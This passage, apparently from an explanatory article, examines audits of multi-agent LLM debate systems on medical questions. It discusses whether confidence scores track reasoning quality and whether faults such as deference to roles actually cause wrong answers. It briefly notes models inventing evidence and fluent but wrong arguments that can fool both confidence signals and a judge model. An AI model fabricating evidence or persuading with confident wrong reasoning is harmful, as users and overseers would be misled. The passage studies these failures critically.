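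This is the most direct link between the conduct of a debate and its accuracy in any of these audits, but part of it may result from the formulas themselves. On multiple-choice questions, the engagement score counts changes of answer. A group with a wrong majority usually can't recover unless someone changes their answer, so groups where nobody does score low and mostly stay wrong. The test also covers few questions, and accuracy leveled off or fell at the highest values of several measures.

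### Confidence and the quality of reasons

Reading transcripts takes time, so a signal of reasoning quality from the model itself would be useful. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these probabilities are higher when the reasoning is good. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores for an essay, and another criticized the argument. GPT-5-mini rated both on how well they followed instructions, justified their claims and used evidence. It also marked serious failures, such as invented evidence.

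Confidence correlated more strongly with the ratings of the advocate's reasoning (0.34 on average) than with those of the critic's (0.18). When one of two responses had a serious failure, confidence identified the bad one 80 percent of the time for the advocate and 63 percent for the critic. A critic's false objection would therefore be hard to detect from confidence. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best. They don't report any human check of GPT-5-mini's ratings.

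Keramati and colleagues report only how confidence relates to another model's assessment of the reasoning, so their results do not show whether either signal tracks correctness. A fluent, well-organized argument for a wrong answer could score well on both. They plan to test this on math and factual questions.

### Whether removing a fault would correct the answer

An audit with accurate labels can show how common a fault is, but not that the fault caused a wrong answer, because it may be just as common in debates that end with the right one. The clearest example is repetition of earlier views, which appeared in 98.4 percent of the medical cases even though the six systems answered about 73 percent of questions correctly. Its presence is therefore almost no help in identifying which answers were wrong.

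Comparing whole systems also does not show whether this kind of fault lowers accuracy. The auditor found undue reliance on roles or style in 49.4 percent of cases from a system called MedAgents, which had an average accuracy of 73.3 percent. The auditor found the same fault in only 10.6 percent of cases from HealthcareAgent, but its accuracy was 70.2 percent. HealthcareAgent merges opinions only once, so the fault has fewer chances to occur, and the two systems differ in many other ways. A single model with no discussion averaged 73.7 percent. Across all 144 combinations of system, model and test, discussion beat the single model 57 times, tied 17 times and lost 70 times.

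If the audit's 5.1 percent rate is accurate, rescuing every correct minority that was overridden would raise accuracy by at most about five percentage points. About 27 percent of answers were wrong, so most of the errors must have had other causes. A real remedy would also overturn some correct majorities, as AgentAuditor did.

Removing one fault can also make another worse. A coordinator that trusts the radiologist without looking at the scan makes the mistake of relying on a role. But in one audited brain scan, two other votes overruled a radiology agent that had correctly seen enlarged ventricles, and trusting the radiologist would have given the right answer.

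Testing whether a fault matters requires changing only that fault. Zhu and colleagues have released their transcripts, so someone could rerun just the final decision, once with the role names hidden and once with them left in as a control. Counting the answers that change from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, would show whether reliance on roles reduces accuracy.
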